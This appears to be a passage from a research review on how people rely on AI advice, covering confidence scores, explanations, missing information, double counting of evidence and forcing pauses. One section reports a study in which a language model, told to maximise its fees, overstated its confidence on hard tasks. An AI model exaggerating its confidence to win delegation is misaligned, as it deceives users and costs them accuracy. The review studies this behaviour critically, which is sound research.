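Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, compared people who saw calibrated confidence scores with people who saw none. Their 72 participants predicted whether individuals in US census data earned more than $50,000. Each participant did 20 practice cases and 40 that counted, and got feedback on every case. The score was a frequency, such as the model being right eight times out of ten on similar individuals.

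Participants who saw the scores relied on the AI more when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to rely on it slightly less when it was below 60%. Without the scores, participants relied on it about equally at every confidence level. The interaction between showing the scores and confidence level was significant (F(4,256) = 15.8, p < .001). Zhang, Liao and Bellamy call this trust calibration, although they measured reliance. Showing the scores did not make participants' final decisions significantly more accurate.

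The threshold rule explains why. Participants working alone were right in 65% of cases and the AI in 75%, and the AI was more accurate than they were at every confidence level. They would have done best on average by always following it, so they had no reason to treat low scores differently. The scores did make them switch to the AI's answer more often when confidence was high, but they seldom disagreed with it in those cases.

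Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested confidence scores on people who were often more accurate than the aid. They asked 131 students to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles should carry out a mission. Students had up to 25 seconds per mission to weigh each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, adjusting these for conditions such as rain. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time, whereas the students had chosen correctly in 82% to 84% of practice missions without it.

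About half the students also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They learned in training that these labels meant 60% and 90%, which matched the aid's actual accuracy. Every student did 100 missions with a basic display, which showed how much weight the aid gave each factor, and 100 with a more transparent one. The transparent display added charts showing how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had taken into account.

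| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 85% | 72% | 1.79 |
| Basic, with confidence | 87% | 72% | 1.83 |
| Transparent | 91% | 73% | 2.18 |
| Transparent, with confidence | 91% | 73% | 2.13 |

Transparency improved students' ability to tell right advice from wrong (p < .001). The confidence labels had no overall effect on this ability and changed only how readily students agreed with the aid. When the aid was highly confident, students accepted 91% of right advice and rejected 64% of wrong advice, compared with 87% and 74% when it was somewhat confident. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong was about the same at each confidence level.

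### Why the confidence studies disagree

These three experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest. In all of them, people agreed more with advice that looked confident. Only Fregosi and colleagues found a large difference in accuracy, and they compared helpful labels with misleading ones. The other two compared scores with no scores, and neither found a clear gain in accuracy.

Poor training probably doesn't explain the lack of a gain. Tatasciore and colleagues told students what the labels meant and gave them feedback on all 200 missions, whereas Fregosi and colleagues' participants got neither. The display format doesn't seem to explain it either. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy used frequencies, and Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which numeric ratings, likelihood ratios and percentages did not improve people's use of an aid.

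A better explanation for the vehicle task is that students could already check the advice well, so the labels could help them only a little. Signal detection theory gives a rough limit on the benefit. With a *d′* of 2, a person who knows only that the aid is right 75% of the time can score at most about 87%. If she also knows whether each recommendation has a 60% or a 90% chance of being right, that maximum rises to about 89%. Even with a *d′* of 1, the labels would raise the maximum by less than three points. An experiment of this size could easily miss such a gain.

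Labels can add much more if low confidence means the advice is probably wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with McGuirl and Sarter's experiment on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which confidence information made pilots less likely to follow bad advice. That aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% when it was low. In a two-option task where both levels were equally common, a user who couldn't check the advice could score 82% by accepting the confident recommendations and reversing the others, compared with 57% by accepting them all. Reversing advice that is right 60% of the time would make her less accurate.

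Time pressure may also matter. Tatasciore and colleagues point to studies in which graded alarms helped people who were doing a second task at the same time. Someone who can't check everything could use the scores to decide what to check, but the students in the vehicle experiment had only one mission to consider and didn't need to ration their attention. This explanation seems plausible, but nobody has yet tested it by adding a second task to that experiment.

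### Why an explanation can fail to expose an error

An agent normally explains a recommendation by giving reasons for it, whether the recommendation is right or wrong. The explanation is useful as a warning only if explanations for wrong recommendations tend to look less convincing. Suppose the agent is right in 75% of cases, which is odds of 3 to 1. If its explanations look convincing in 80% of the cases it gets right and 80% of those it gets wrong, a convincing explanation leaves the odds at 3 to 1. If the figure for wrong recommendations is only 40%, the odds rise to 6 to 1 after a convincing explanation and fall to 1 to 1 after an unconvincing one.

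Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested explanations in their income task with bar charts that showed how much each attribute had pushed the prediction up or down. In principle, a user could spot an uncertain prediction by noticing that the bars in each direction nearly cancelled out. The researchers suspect that participants instead checked whether the longest bars made sense. Being married was often the main reason for predicting a high income, which looked sensible whether or not the model was confident.

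Participants with these charts did not switch to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was higher, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. However, the experimenters compared only nine people who saw the explanations with nine who saw confidence scores and nine who saw only the prediction, which is far too few to rule out a useful effect.

Explanations can also make people more confident in their decisions without making them better at the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when explanations appeared after the AI's prediction, but accuracy did not improve. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations from language models increased participants' confidence in the answers but not their ability to tell right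 answers from wrong ones.

Explanations do not always have this effect on confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants were about equally confident whether they saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation (p = .652). They were more confident when the AI expressed high certainty (p < .001). *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* found that seeing the AI's prediction slightly raised confidence, but found no evidence that explanations raised it further.

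The transparent display in the vehicle experiment worked better, probably because students could check it. If the aid had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was on the map but missing from the aid's chart. If it had miscalculated the effect, the two figures didn't match. This fits a finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues, cited by Gor and colleagues, that explanations help most when they reveal where and why the AI might fail. The one-sentence explanations in the Mars landing task could also be checked, because the charts they cited often contradicted the wrong recommendations.

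Even the transparent display mainly helped students accept correct advice. They rejected 72% of wrong advice with the basic display and 73% with the transparent one. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people don't always study such information closely enough to validate the advice. Checking was also harder because in 10% of the missions where the recommendation was correct, the aid had made an error that didn't affect its choice. Students who found a mistake therefore had to work out whether it mattered before rejecting the advice.

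### Explanations and people who think they know the task

An explanation's effect may also depend on how much people think they already know. Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019), in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, had 529 people play the Diner's Dilemma, a game in which three diners each order a cheap hotdog or an expensive lobster every round and split the bill equally. In a single round, lobster is always better for the individual, but everyone does better if all three order hotdogs. The other two diners were computer-controlled and tended to copy the participant's last choice.

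Participants could get a dish recommendation by moving the mouse over an AI adviser called the Dining Guru. For some participants, the Guru also displayed a bar chart of the points they could expect from each dish. The experimenters varied how often the Guru made errors and whether participants had to give it their own estimates of the other diners' behaviour.

Explanations had no general effect on how often people followed the advice. Only the quarter of participants who reported the least familiarity with such games followed it more often when given explanations, about 40% of the time compared with about 30% without them. A significant effect in only one quarter doesn't establish that the quarters differ, but the result fits the idea that explanations mainly influence people who feel they need advice.

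People who claimed more familiarity scored lower on a test of the game's rules and strategy. They also said they trusted the Guru more but followed it less, another case in which trust did not match reliance. Following the Guru would generally have helped, because even its most error-prone version chose the best dish in 60% of rounds, compared with 59% for the participants. The increase in agreement among unfamiliar players was therefore probably beneficial, but it doesn't show that they became better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

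Schaffer and colleagues also report that explanations led to automation bias in people who claimed the most familiarity, but the experiment found that explanations lowered these people's situation awareness. When the experimenters hid the game and asked participants to estimate how the other diners had been behaving, people in the most familiar quarter did worse if they had seen explanations, though they did not follow the Guru significantly more often. Schaffer and colleagues think the extra information overloaded them, which is a real problem but not automation bias in the usual sense of accepting more bad advice.

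### When the agent gains from being trusted

A confidence score may be miscalibrated by mistake, but an agent could also overstate its confidence to get more work. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who sees an AI agent's stated confidence before deciding whether to delegate each task to it. She can do the task herself, which always succeeds but takes effort worth 0.50, or pay the agent 0.10. Success is worth 1.00. The agent has an 85% chance of success on easy tasks and a 15% chance on hard ones, and only the agent knows whether a task is easy or hard.

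The user earns 0.50 by doing the task herself. If she delegates, she earns on average the agent's chance of success minus 0.10, so she should delegate only when that chance is above 60%, which is true only of easy tasks. The agent earns its fee whether or not it succeeds. Some agents always report their confidence honestly, while strategic ones report whatever earns them the most over two rounds. The user doesn't know whether her agent is honest or strategic, or whether it finds 80% of tasks easy or only 20%. She updates her beliefs after each report and, if she delegated, after each result.

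Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic agents will not settle into honest reporting in this game. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would blame bad luck when a confident report was followed by failure. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task without damaging its reputation. The agent's only reason for restraint is the risk of losing the next fee, so it exaggerates more when it cares mostly about the current one.

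Arghal and colleagues tested how a real model reports its confidence by putting gpt-oss-120b, a language model from OpenAI, in the agent's position. They told it that it was strategic and able, gave it its true chance of success, and instructed it to maximise its payoff. They varied the user's beliefs about the agent and the weight on the first round, and collected 3,999 valid reports. The model reported high confidence on 56% of hard tasks and 98% of easy ones. Because it was given the true probabilities, its high reports on hard tasks were not due to errors in estimating them.

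Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much a naive user, who takes every report at face value, would lose from this behaviour. Averaged over the beliefs they tested, this user loses 68% of the potential gain from working with a completely honest agent rather than no agent. They attribute 71% of that loss to information the reports no longer contain. Even a user who knew exactly how often the agent exaggerated could not recover this part, because a confident report on a hard task looks the same as one on an easy task.

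The 68% figure depends heavily on the assumed mix of agents. Over 100 tasks, a user with an honest, able agent gains 0.25 on each of 80 easy tasks, or 20 in total. If the agent instead exaggerates on 56% of the 20 hard tasks, she wrongly delegates about 11 of them and loses 0.45 on each, or about a quarter of her gain. With a less able agent, only 20 tasks are easy, so she gains 5 on those but loses about 20 because the agent exaggerates on about 45 of the 80 hard tasks. Arghal and colleagues report the same pattern over both rounds. If every agent is strategic, the naive user's loss is 36% of the potential gain when all agents are able and 562% when none are.

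The estimate also seems to rely partly on theory. Those two figures match the average of a first round in which the agent exaggerates on 56% of hard tasks and a second in which it exaggerates on all of them, as the theory predicts for a final round. The experimenters measured only first-round reports, in which the language model exaggerated less than the theory predicts. It might also do so in the second round.

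Other assumptions make the result hard to apply to existing products. The user can't check the work before accepting it, and the agent receives its fee even when it fails. The experiment used one language model, and the size of the loss depended on the wording of the prompt. The 68% figure came from the wording that produced the smallest loss of those tested, and another wording produced a loss of 85%. Most importantly, the prompt told the model to maximise its fees. Arghal and colleagues argue that training on human feedback could create similar incentives unintentionally, but this experiment doesn't test whether it has.

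They also tried the game with real multiple-choice mathematics questions, for which the model had to estimate its own chance of being right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82% and its accuracy 73%. The game's incentives widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 10 points to 19. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%, accuracy was 87% outside the game and 74% within it. The difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers also fell, from 28.5 points to 13.9. Users could learn to discount confidence that was always too high by the same amount, but no fixed discount would restore that difference.

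## Facts that the user has and the agent lacks

When the parole examiner learns of a job offer that isn't in the prisoner's file, the agent's confidence score and explanation can't reflect it, so she has to work out for herself how the offer affects the case.

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, call this information asymmetry, meaning that the person and the AI have different information. They distinguish it from capability asymmetry, in which both process the same information differently. If the examiner sees only the file the agent used, she can contribute only by interpreting it better, and an improved model might remove that advantage. But even an improved model could only guess at the job offer from other entries in the file, such as the prisoner's work history.

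The value of such a fact follows the formula for a known pattern of errors, *q* × (*h* − *p*). Say one prisoner in ten has a job offer that is missing from the file, and the agent is right in 60% of these cases. If the examiner knows about the offers and is right in 80% of these cases, deciding them herself makes her overall accuracy 0.1 × 20 = 2 percentage points higher than if she always followed the agent. If she gives the offers too much weight and is right in only 50% of these cases, her overall accuracy is 1 point lower.

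The user also needs to know which facts the agent lacks. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) describes field research on workers who screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. The workers used information from callers that the risk model did not have, and were less likely to miss children at risk than if they had relied on the model alone. But in interviews they were unsure what information the model had. A worker who is unsure might ignore an important detail because she assumes the model's score already includes it.

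### House prices with hidden features

House-price experiments provide the clearest evidence that people can improve an AI's prediction by adding facts it lacks. Hemmer and colleagues trained a model to predict prices from tabular data, then gave people both its prediction and a photograph of the house, which the model had not used. Their estimates were more accurate than those of either the people or the model alone. Having the photograph increased the part of the gain that comes from following whichever of the two is more accurate on a particular house. This fits the proposed mechanism, since a photograph should help most when the tabular data are misleading.

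Holstein and colleagues tested whether telling people what information a model lacks helps them. Their 664 participants predicted the prices of 24 houses from eight features and a model's prediction. The experimenters withheld three of the features from the model: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the house's material and finish. Participants saw the true price after each of the first 12 houses. They received no feedback on the last 12, and the results come from those.

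One group was not told what information the model lacked. A second was told at the start which three features were missing, and a third was also reminded with every house. On average, participants' predictions were $17,841 closer to the true price than the model's (p < .001). The margin was $17,466 in the first group, $15,560 in the second and $20,226 in the third. Neither intervention significantly improved accuracy overall, and the initial message alone made people with little experience of browsing for homes less accurate.

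Constant reminders did change how people reached their answers. Without them, experienced participants often disregarded the model, and one who had seen only the initial message said its predictions didn't help because they "were missing information". With constant reminders, experienced participants' answers looked more like a combination of the model's prediction and the hidden features. One said they started from the prediction, assuming it was for an average house, and then adjusted for the bathrooms and the quality of the materials.

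It is sensible to adjust a model's prediction for a fact it lacks, but the size of the adjustment should depend on how much the fact adds to what the model already has. Including the rating of material and finish raised the model's accuracy by 6.2%, whereas including the type of heating raised it by only 0.8%. Heating predicts price well on its own, but the model's other features already conveyed most of the same information. During training, the reminders led inexperienced participants to try to use heating anyway. They had stopped by the last 12 houses, presumably because the feedback had shown them that it didn't help.

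The experiment doesn't establish how much the hidden features contributed to people's advantage over the model, because every participant saw them. No group worked without the model, so we also can't tell whether its predictions made people more accurate. The conditions favoured the people. The experimenters withheld from the model the three features that individually best predicted price, which cut its accuracy from 81% to 70%, and showed participants those features in a short list that took seconds to read.

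### Radiologists with and without clinical history

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a full two-by-two test with 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 patients. The radiologists always saw a chest X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

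The AI had learned from 224,316 X-rays and used only the image. A patient's history can help interpret the image. For example, a cloudy area on an X-ray is often pus from pneumonia, but if the patient has no cough, it is more likely to be blood, and cancer becomes a more likely cause.

Each radiologist worked under all four conditions. Most never saw the same patient twice, but 33 diagnosed each patient under every condition, with at least two weeks between readings. Another 35 read each case first without the AI and then with it. For each possible finding, the radiologists stated the probability that it was present and whether they recommended treatment or follow-up.

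Many of these findings have no definitive test, so the experimenters compared the answers with the opinions of five experienced chest radiologists. A finding counted as present if the average probability these experts gave it was above 50%. The main outcome was how far a participant's stated probability was from this standard. A radiologist who gave a 30% probability to a finding that was present would be off by 0.7.

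Clinical history reduced this distance by 4.0% (p < .05), while the AI's predictions had no significant effect on average. The interaction between the two was also indistinguishable from zero, so there is no sign that having the AI changed how much history helped radiologists. The benefit of history was small in absolute terms, since 4% of the experiment-wide average distance of 0.22 is about 0.01.

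The experts who set the standard had also seen the patient's clinical history. If that history misled them, it would probably have moved participants towards the same error, and the experiment would have counted this as an improvement. But the main analysis may understate the value of history, because it covered two broad findings, airspace opacity and abnormalities around the heart. A cough is better evidence of what caused a cloudy area than of whether one is present. However, the results were similar when Agarwal and colleagues included more specific findings.

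### Why the predictions helped so little

The AI was good enough to help most of these radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by the chance that a patient with a finding is given a higher probability of having it than a patient without it. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its predictions with theirs would have scored 0.88. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' answers 18% closer to them.

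Gains and losses cancel out in the average. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when its predicted probability was in the middle of the range. It also improved accuracy among radiologists who had been unsure, but reduced it among those who had been confident, and usually right, that nothing was there.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how radiologists combine the two sources:

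log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable its prediction would be if the finding were present than if it were absent. An ideal reasoner would set both weights to 1 and count only what the AI adds to her own reading. In the best-fitting version of the model, the weight on the AI's evidence, *b*, is 0.26, and the other weight, *d*, is 0.88. If the AI's evidence favours a finding by 10 to 1, radiologists react as if it favoured the finding by about 1.8 to 1.

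Giving the AI too little weight would waste some of its value, but it can't by itself explain why seeing the AI's prediction made some decisions worse, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the right answer. The harm comes from radiologists' second mistake of treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both come from the same X-ray.

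Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and estimates the probability at 50%, while an AI that reads X-rays better than she does estimates it at 30%. If she has no other information, she should move down towards 30%. But if she treats the AI's estimate as independent of her own, she will count it as evidence for the finding, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. It raises the odds from 1 to 9 up to 3 to 7, a factor of about 3.9, and applying this factor to her own even odds would give 79%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would reach only 59%, which is still a move in the wrong direction.

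The radiologists showed this pattern. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they gave higher probabilities after seeing it, whereas ideal reasoning would have lowered them on average. Among radiologists who read the same cases with and without the AI, treating the two sources as independent would move them the wrong way in 22.5% of assessments. In these, the AI increased the distance from the standard by 0.042. In the 25.1% where the model predicts a benefit, the AI reduced the distance by 0.095. In the rest, where the prediction is ambiguous, the distance rose by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, the three effects add up to almost zero.

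The experimenters had told participants that the AI used only the X-ray, so radiologists apparently made this mistake despite knowing what information the AI had. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the average effects, because Agarwal and colleagues had not registered the analysis in advance and chose the best of three main models. They also leave open whether radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the AI works.

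### Double counting

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, study the general form of this mistake, which they call correlation neglect. Their example shows how much it matters whether two sources are independent. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the probability of disease is 6.5%. A second flag raises it to 83.1% if the two flags are independent.

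Now suppose the doctor and the AI both rely on the same blood test and flag exactly the same patients. The AI's flag then adds no information, and the probability that a flagged patient is ill is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes the flag as independent confirmation will believe the probability is 83.1% and may order a dangerous treatment for a patient who is probably healthy.

Amin and colleagues build a model in which the world contains many small clues about an unknown quantity, and the person and the AI each see some of them. Overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The precision of a source is the inverse of its error variance, and it increases with the number of clues the source uses. If τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the person's clues and τ_A that of the AI's, then a person who ignores the overlap has an expected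 squared error of

1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*², where *T* = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the error she would have if the sources were independent, and the second is the error that overlap adds. If she already has fewer than half of the AI's clues, the AI always helps her. If she has more than half, the AI helps only when its precision exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), and a weaker AI makes her less accurate. When the overlap is higher still, she is never more accurate with the AI than the better of the two would be alone.

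The formula also implies that it is safer to give a user facts the agent lacks than facts it has already used. Suppose τ₀, τ_H and τ_A all equal 1, with no overlap at first. The user then receives additional clues with a precision of 0.5, which are either new or copied from the agent's inputs.

| Additional clues | User's error alone | User's error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.33 |
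| Facts the AI lacks | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Half of the AI's own inputs | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Seeing the AI's inputs improves a user's own judgement as much as seeing facts the AI lacks. But if she sees the AI's inputs, she counts them once in her own view and again in the AI's advice, and becomes less accurate with the AI than she was before she saw them.

This result assumes a user who never allows for overlap. In the Mars experiment, showing people the agent's inputs seems to have improved their final decisions, perhaps because they used the inputs to check the recommendation rather than simply adding the two together. The model also assumes that users give the AI's advice the full weight its accuracy deserves, but Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave it about a quarter of that weight. Underweighting the advice limits the damage from double counting. Amin and colleagues do not test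 their model on data.

The overlap between what the AI and the user know may persist as AI improves. If a better model draws more clues from the same pool of records, the share that the user already knows will stay about the same. That share changes only when the AI gains access to a new kind of information or users start paying attention to different things.

### When advice crowds out context

Double counting makes people misjudge evidence they have considered, but advice might also stop them from considering it. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, argues that this happens to radiologists. Without AI, clinical history improved their agreement with a fully informed benchmark most in the cases where the history had the greatest measured value. When they also saw the AI's predictions, the relationship reversed, and they ended up farther from the benchmark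 in those cases.

The paper's abstract does not identify the source of the data. It describes an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with varied access to AI predictions and clinical history. Agarwal and colleagues ran a very similar experiment and planned to publish their dataset. If both papers analyse the same experiment, their results don't confirm each other. The results could both be correct, because clinical history can help equally on average with and without the AI, as Agarwal and colleagues found, even if the AI reduces that benefit in some cases and increases it in others.

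If the AI makes the information from the image more precise, a radiologist should rely less on clinical history. But the paper reports that the contribution of history fell by about 2.6 times as much as this justifies. Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions remained active but engaged less with the history, and their answers stayed closer to the AI's. The paper therefore attributes the drop to a shift of attention rather than reduced effort.

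The reversal has another possible explanation. An AI that sees only the image will tend to be most wrong in the cases where history matters most. If radiologists moved a fixed fraction of the way towards its prediction in every case, their assessments would suffer most in those cases, even if they read the history as carefully as before. The drop in engagement with the history is evidence that this is not the full explanation, but both effects could be present.

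The reversal could be partly a statistical artefact, depending on how the paper measured the value of history, which the abstract does not explain. Suppose it selected cases where radiologists with history and no AI came unusually close to the benchmark. Some of those successes would be luck, so results on the same cases would look worse under any other condition. Estimating the value of history from a separate set of readings would avoid this.

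Differences between the two tasks may explain why the house-price participants made better use of their extra facts alongside the AI's advice than the radiologists did. The house-price participants had three strong facts in a list of eight and practised with feedback on 12 houses. A radiologist has to find the relevant detail among notes and test results and decide how it bears on the image, with a plausible answer already on the screen. Facts that the agent lacks probably help most when they are prominent and users have learned how far to adjust for them. Users are most likely to neglect these facts when using them takes work that the agent's advice seems to make unnecessary.

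### Dividing the cases

If people combine their own facts with the agent's advice badly, an organisation could assign each case to either the person or the agent. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best policy for airspace opacity, using the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI. Even when missed findings were weighted very heavily, the best policy involved radiologists in only about half of the cases, and in most of those the radiologist worked without the AI. If radiologists had combined the information correctly, the policy would have assigned far more cases to radiologists with the AI.

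A simulation in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) supports a similar conclusion. As the person and the model shared more features, having both contribute to the same case helped less, and letting each take the lead on different cases helped more. Byun and Wilder (2026) show in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that some strategies for combining the two guarantee an improvement if the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the person's, so that one tends to be right where the other is wrong.

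Using the AI's prediction to decide which cases go to a person has a drawback when the user has facts that the agent lacks. The agent may confidently recommend refusing parole because it has no information about the job offer, and a policy that leaves confident cases to the agent alone would never send this one to the examiner. Agarwal and colleagues found that when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, it still did better alone than radiologists did with its help, so errors from missing facts were apparently too rare or too minor to outweigh its advantage in those cases. Where missing facts matter more, an organisation could send a case to a person whenever someone records relevant information that the agent did not receive, but Agarwal and colleagues did not test such a rule.

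## When the information is shown and the effort it takes

Radiologists seem to pay less attention to a patient's clinical history once they have seen an AI's prediction, so it may matter when a system shows each of them. A designer can show contextual information before the agent's advice, alongside it, or only once the user seems to be relying on the agent too much or too little.

Showing the information before the recommendation should reduce anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls her own answer towards it. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) explain in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it with some effort, so they may stop too early when short of time. Showing the information and the recommendation together is quicker and lets the user check the recommendation while she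 is considering it. Holding the information back saves her from reading it in every case, and an occasional warning may be harder to ignore than a permanent display.

### Anchoring on the advice

In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw an AI summary and user reviews, and rated their attitudes and intention to buy. The summary influenced their ratings more when it came before the reviews than after them, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. The ratings had no right or wrong answers, so the experiment shows that the order of presentation changes the AI's influence, but not that it causes mistakes.

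*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathologists' independent estimates with the ones they gave after seeing an AI's figure. On average, they moved about halfway towards the AI's figure, and they seemed to give it more weight under time pressure. The paper calls this a moderate anchoring effect. But a pathologist should move halfway if she and the AI are equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes, so the average alone doesn't establish a bias.

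### Making people think before they accept advice

Doctors use checklists and forced pauses to make themselves reconsider a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied this technique, called cognitive forcing, to AI advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals and explained its suggested replacements.

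In some conditions, the advice appeared at once. In the forcing conditions, participants had to click a button to see it, answer on their own first, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how well they identified the ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

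Forcing reduced over-reliance but did not make people more accurate overall. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so these figures imply that agreement with correct advice fell from about 72% to 67%, which offset most of the benefit. Agreement with wrong advice fell by more. Participants may have become better at judging the advice, but coincidental agreement could also explain the larger drop.

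The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer making people answer first over making them wait.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, but their trust in them and willingness to use them were not significantly lower. The stronger evidence for a trade-off is correlational, since people who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong.

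Forcing also seemed to help people who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who don't. When the AI was wrong, the first group's success at choosing both the ingredient and its replacement rose from 2% to 11%, while the other group's rose from 3% to 6%. The gap was smaller for identifying the ingredient alone, with gains of 21 and 17 points.

Swaroop and colleagues measured how much longer people take when they answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. In their second experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to fictional aliens by applying a set of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but weaker one, worth half a point, 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time.

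| | Average score | Seconds per question | Followed weaker or wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time pressure, advice at once | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| No time pressure, own answer first | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Time pressure, advice at once | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Time pressure, own answer first | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Without time pressure, it made no significant difference whether people saw the advice at once or answered first. Under time pressure, answering first reduced over-reliance (p = .04) but took 14 seconds longer per question (p = .02), and scores did not differ significantly. At these rates, people would earn about 65 points an hour if they saw the advice at once and about 50 if they answered first.

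A designer could limit the added time by slowing down only the users who tend to over-rely on the AI. Among such users under time pressure, answering before seeing the AI's suggestion was associated with a rise in scores on hard questions from 55% to 70%. People who seldom over-relied did about equally well either way. Swaroop and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so the pattern needs a separate test.

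Forcing doesn't always reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The question users must answer may also matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues asked 214 people to review an AI's plan for a writing task before judging its draft. Asking them to identify the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to their mental load, but users thought it was more helpful to consider what would happen if a step changed.

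### Cues that appear when reliance looks wrong

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested a system that interrupts users only when they seem to be making a poor choice. It applies to tasks that a user can either do herself or hand to an agent. Let *P*_auto be the agent's chance of success and *P*_man the user's own. The method has four steps:

1. Observe whether the user chooses the agent or does the task herself, and infer which she thinks is more likely to succeed.
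2. Estimate *P*_auto from the agent's operating conditions and *P*_man from the task or from practice trials.
3. Record over-trust if she chooses the agent when *P*_man is higher, and under-trust if she does the task herself when *P*_auto is higher.
4. Show a cue if she keeps making the poorer choice. In the experiment, the cue appeared if the current choice and at least one of the previous two showed over-trust.

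The method detects reliance rather than trust, because someone may use an agent she distrusts to save time. Okamura and Yamada suggest allowing for this by multiplying *P*_man by a factor γ. If a user is 75% accurate but has a second task to do, a γ of 0.8 would lower the threshold to 60%, so the system would not flag her use of a 65% accurate agent.

In the experiment, participants flew a simulated drone along a road and checked for potholes, either by looking at photographs or by using the drone's automatic inspection. The drone was 90% accurate in good weather and 50% in a storm, while participants were about 86% accurate by themselves in the storm. An indicator always showed the drone's current reliability. Four groups received a cue when the system detected over-trust: a warning sign, a falling tone, a drone with cartoon eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." A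 control group received no cue.

The analysis covered 116 of the 194 participants, because the others strayed off the route and ran out of time. Despite the indicator, the control group manually inspected only 22% of sites during the storm, not significantly more than in good weather. The group with the written message manually inspected 63% (p < .01). The groups with other cues manually inspected 37% to 42%, not significantly more than the control group.

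The message also raised *d′* from 0.38 to 0.92 (p = .04). Here *d′* measures how well the person and drone together distinguished potholes from intact road, not how well the person judged the drone. Accuracy was 72% with the message and 60% without a cue, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups (p = .18).

More manual inspection alone would produce almost exactly this gain. If people are 86% accurate and the drone is 50% accurate, inspecting 22% of sites manually gives 58% accuracy, and inspecting 63% gives 73%. The message therefore seems to have worked by persuading people to take over. They were right to do so because the system had correct information that the drone had become unreliable. With bad estimates, the same message could push people towards the worse option.

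It is also unclear how much the timing mattered. No group saw the written message throughout the storm, so the message may have worked better than the indicator because of its plain wording rather than its timing. Okamura and Yamada tested only over-trust, which leaves open whether a cue would persuade people to use a good agent they had been avoiding.

### Explanations and pauses that depend on trust

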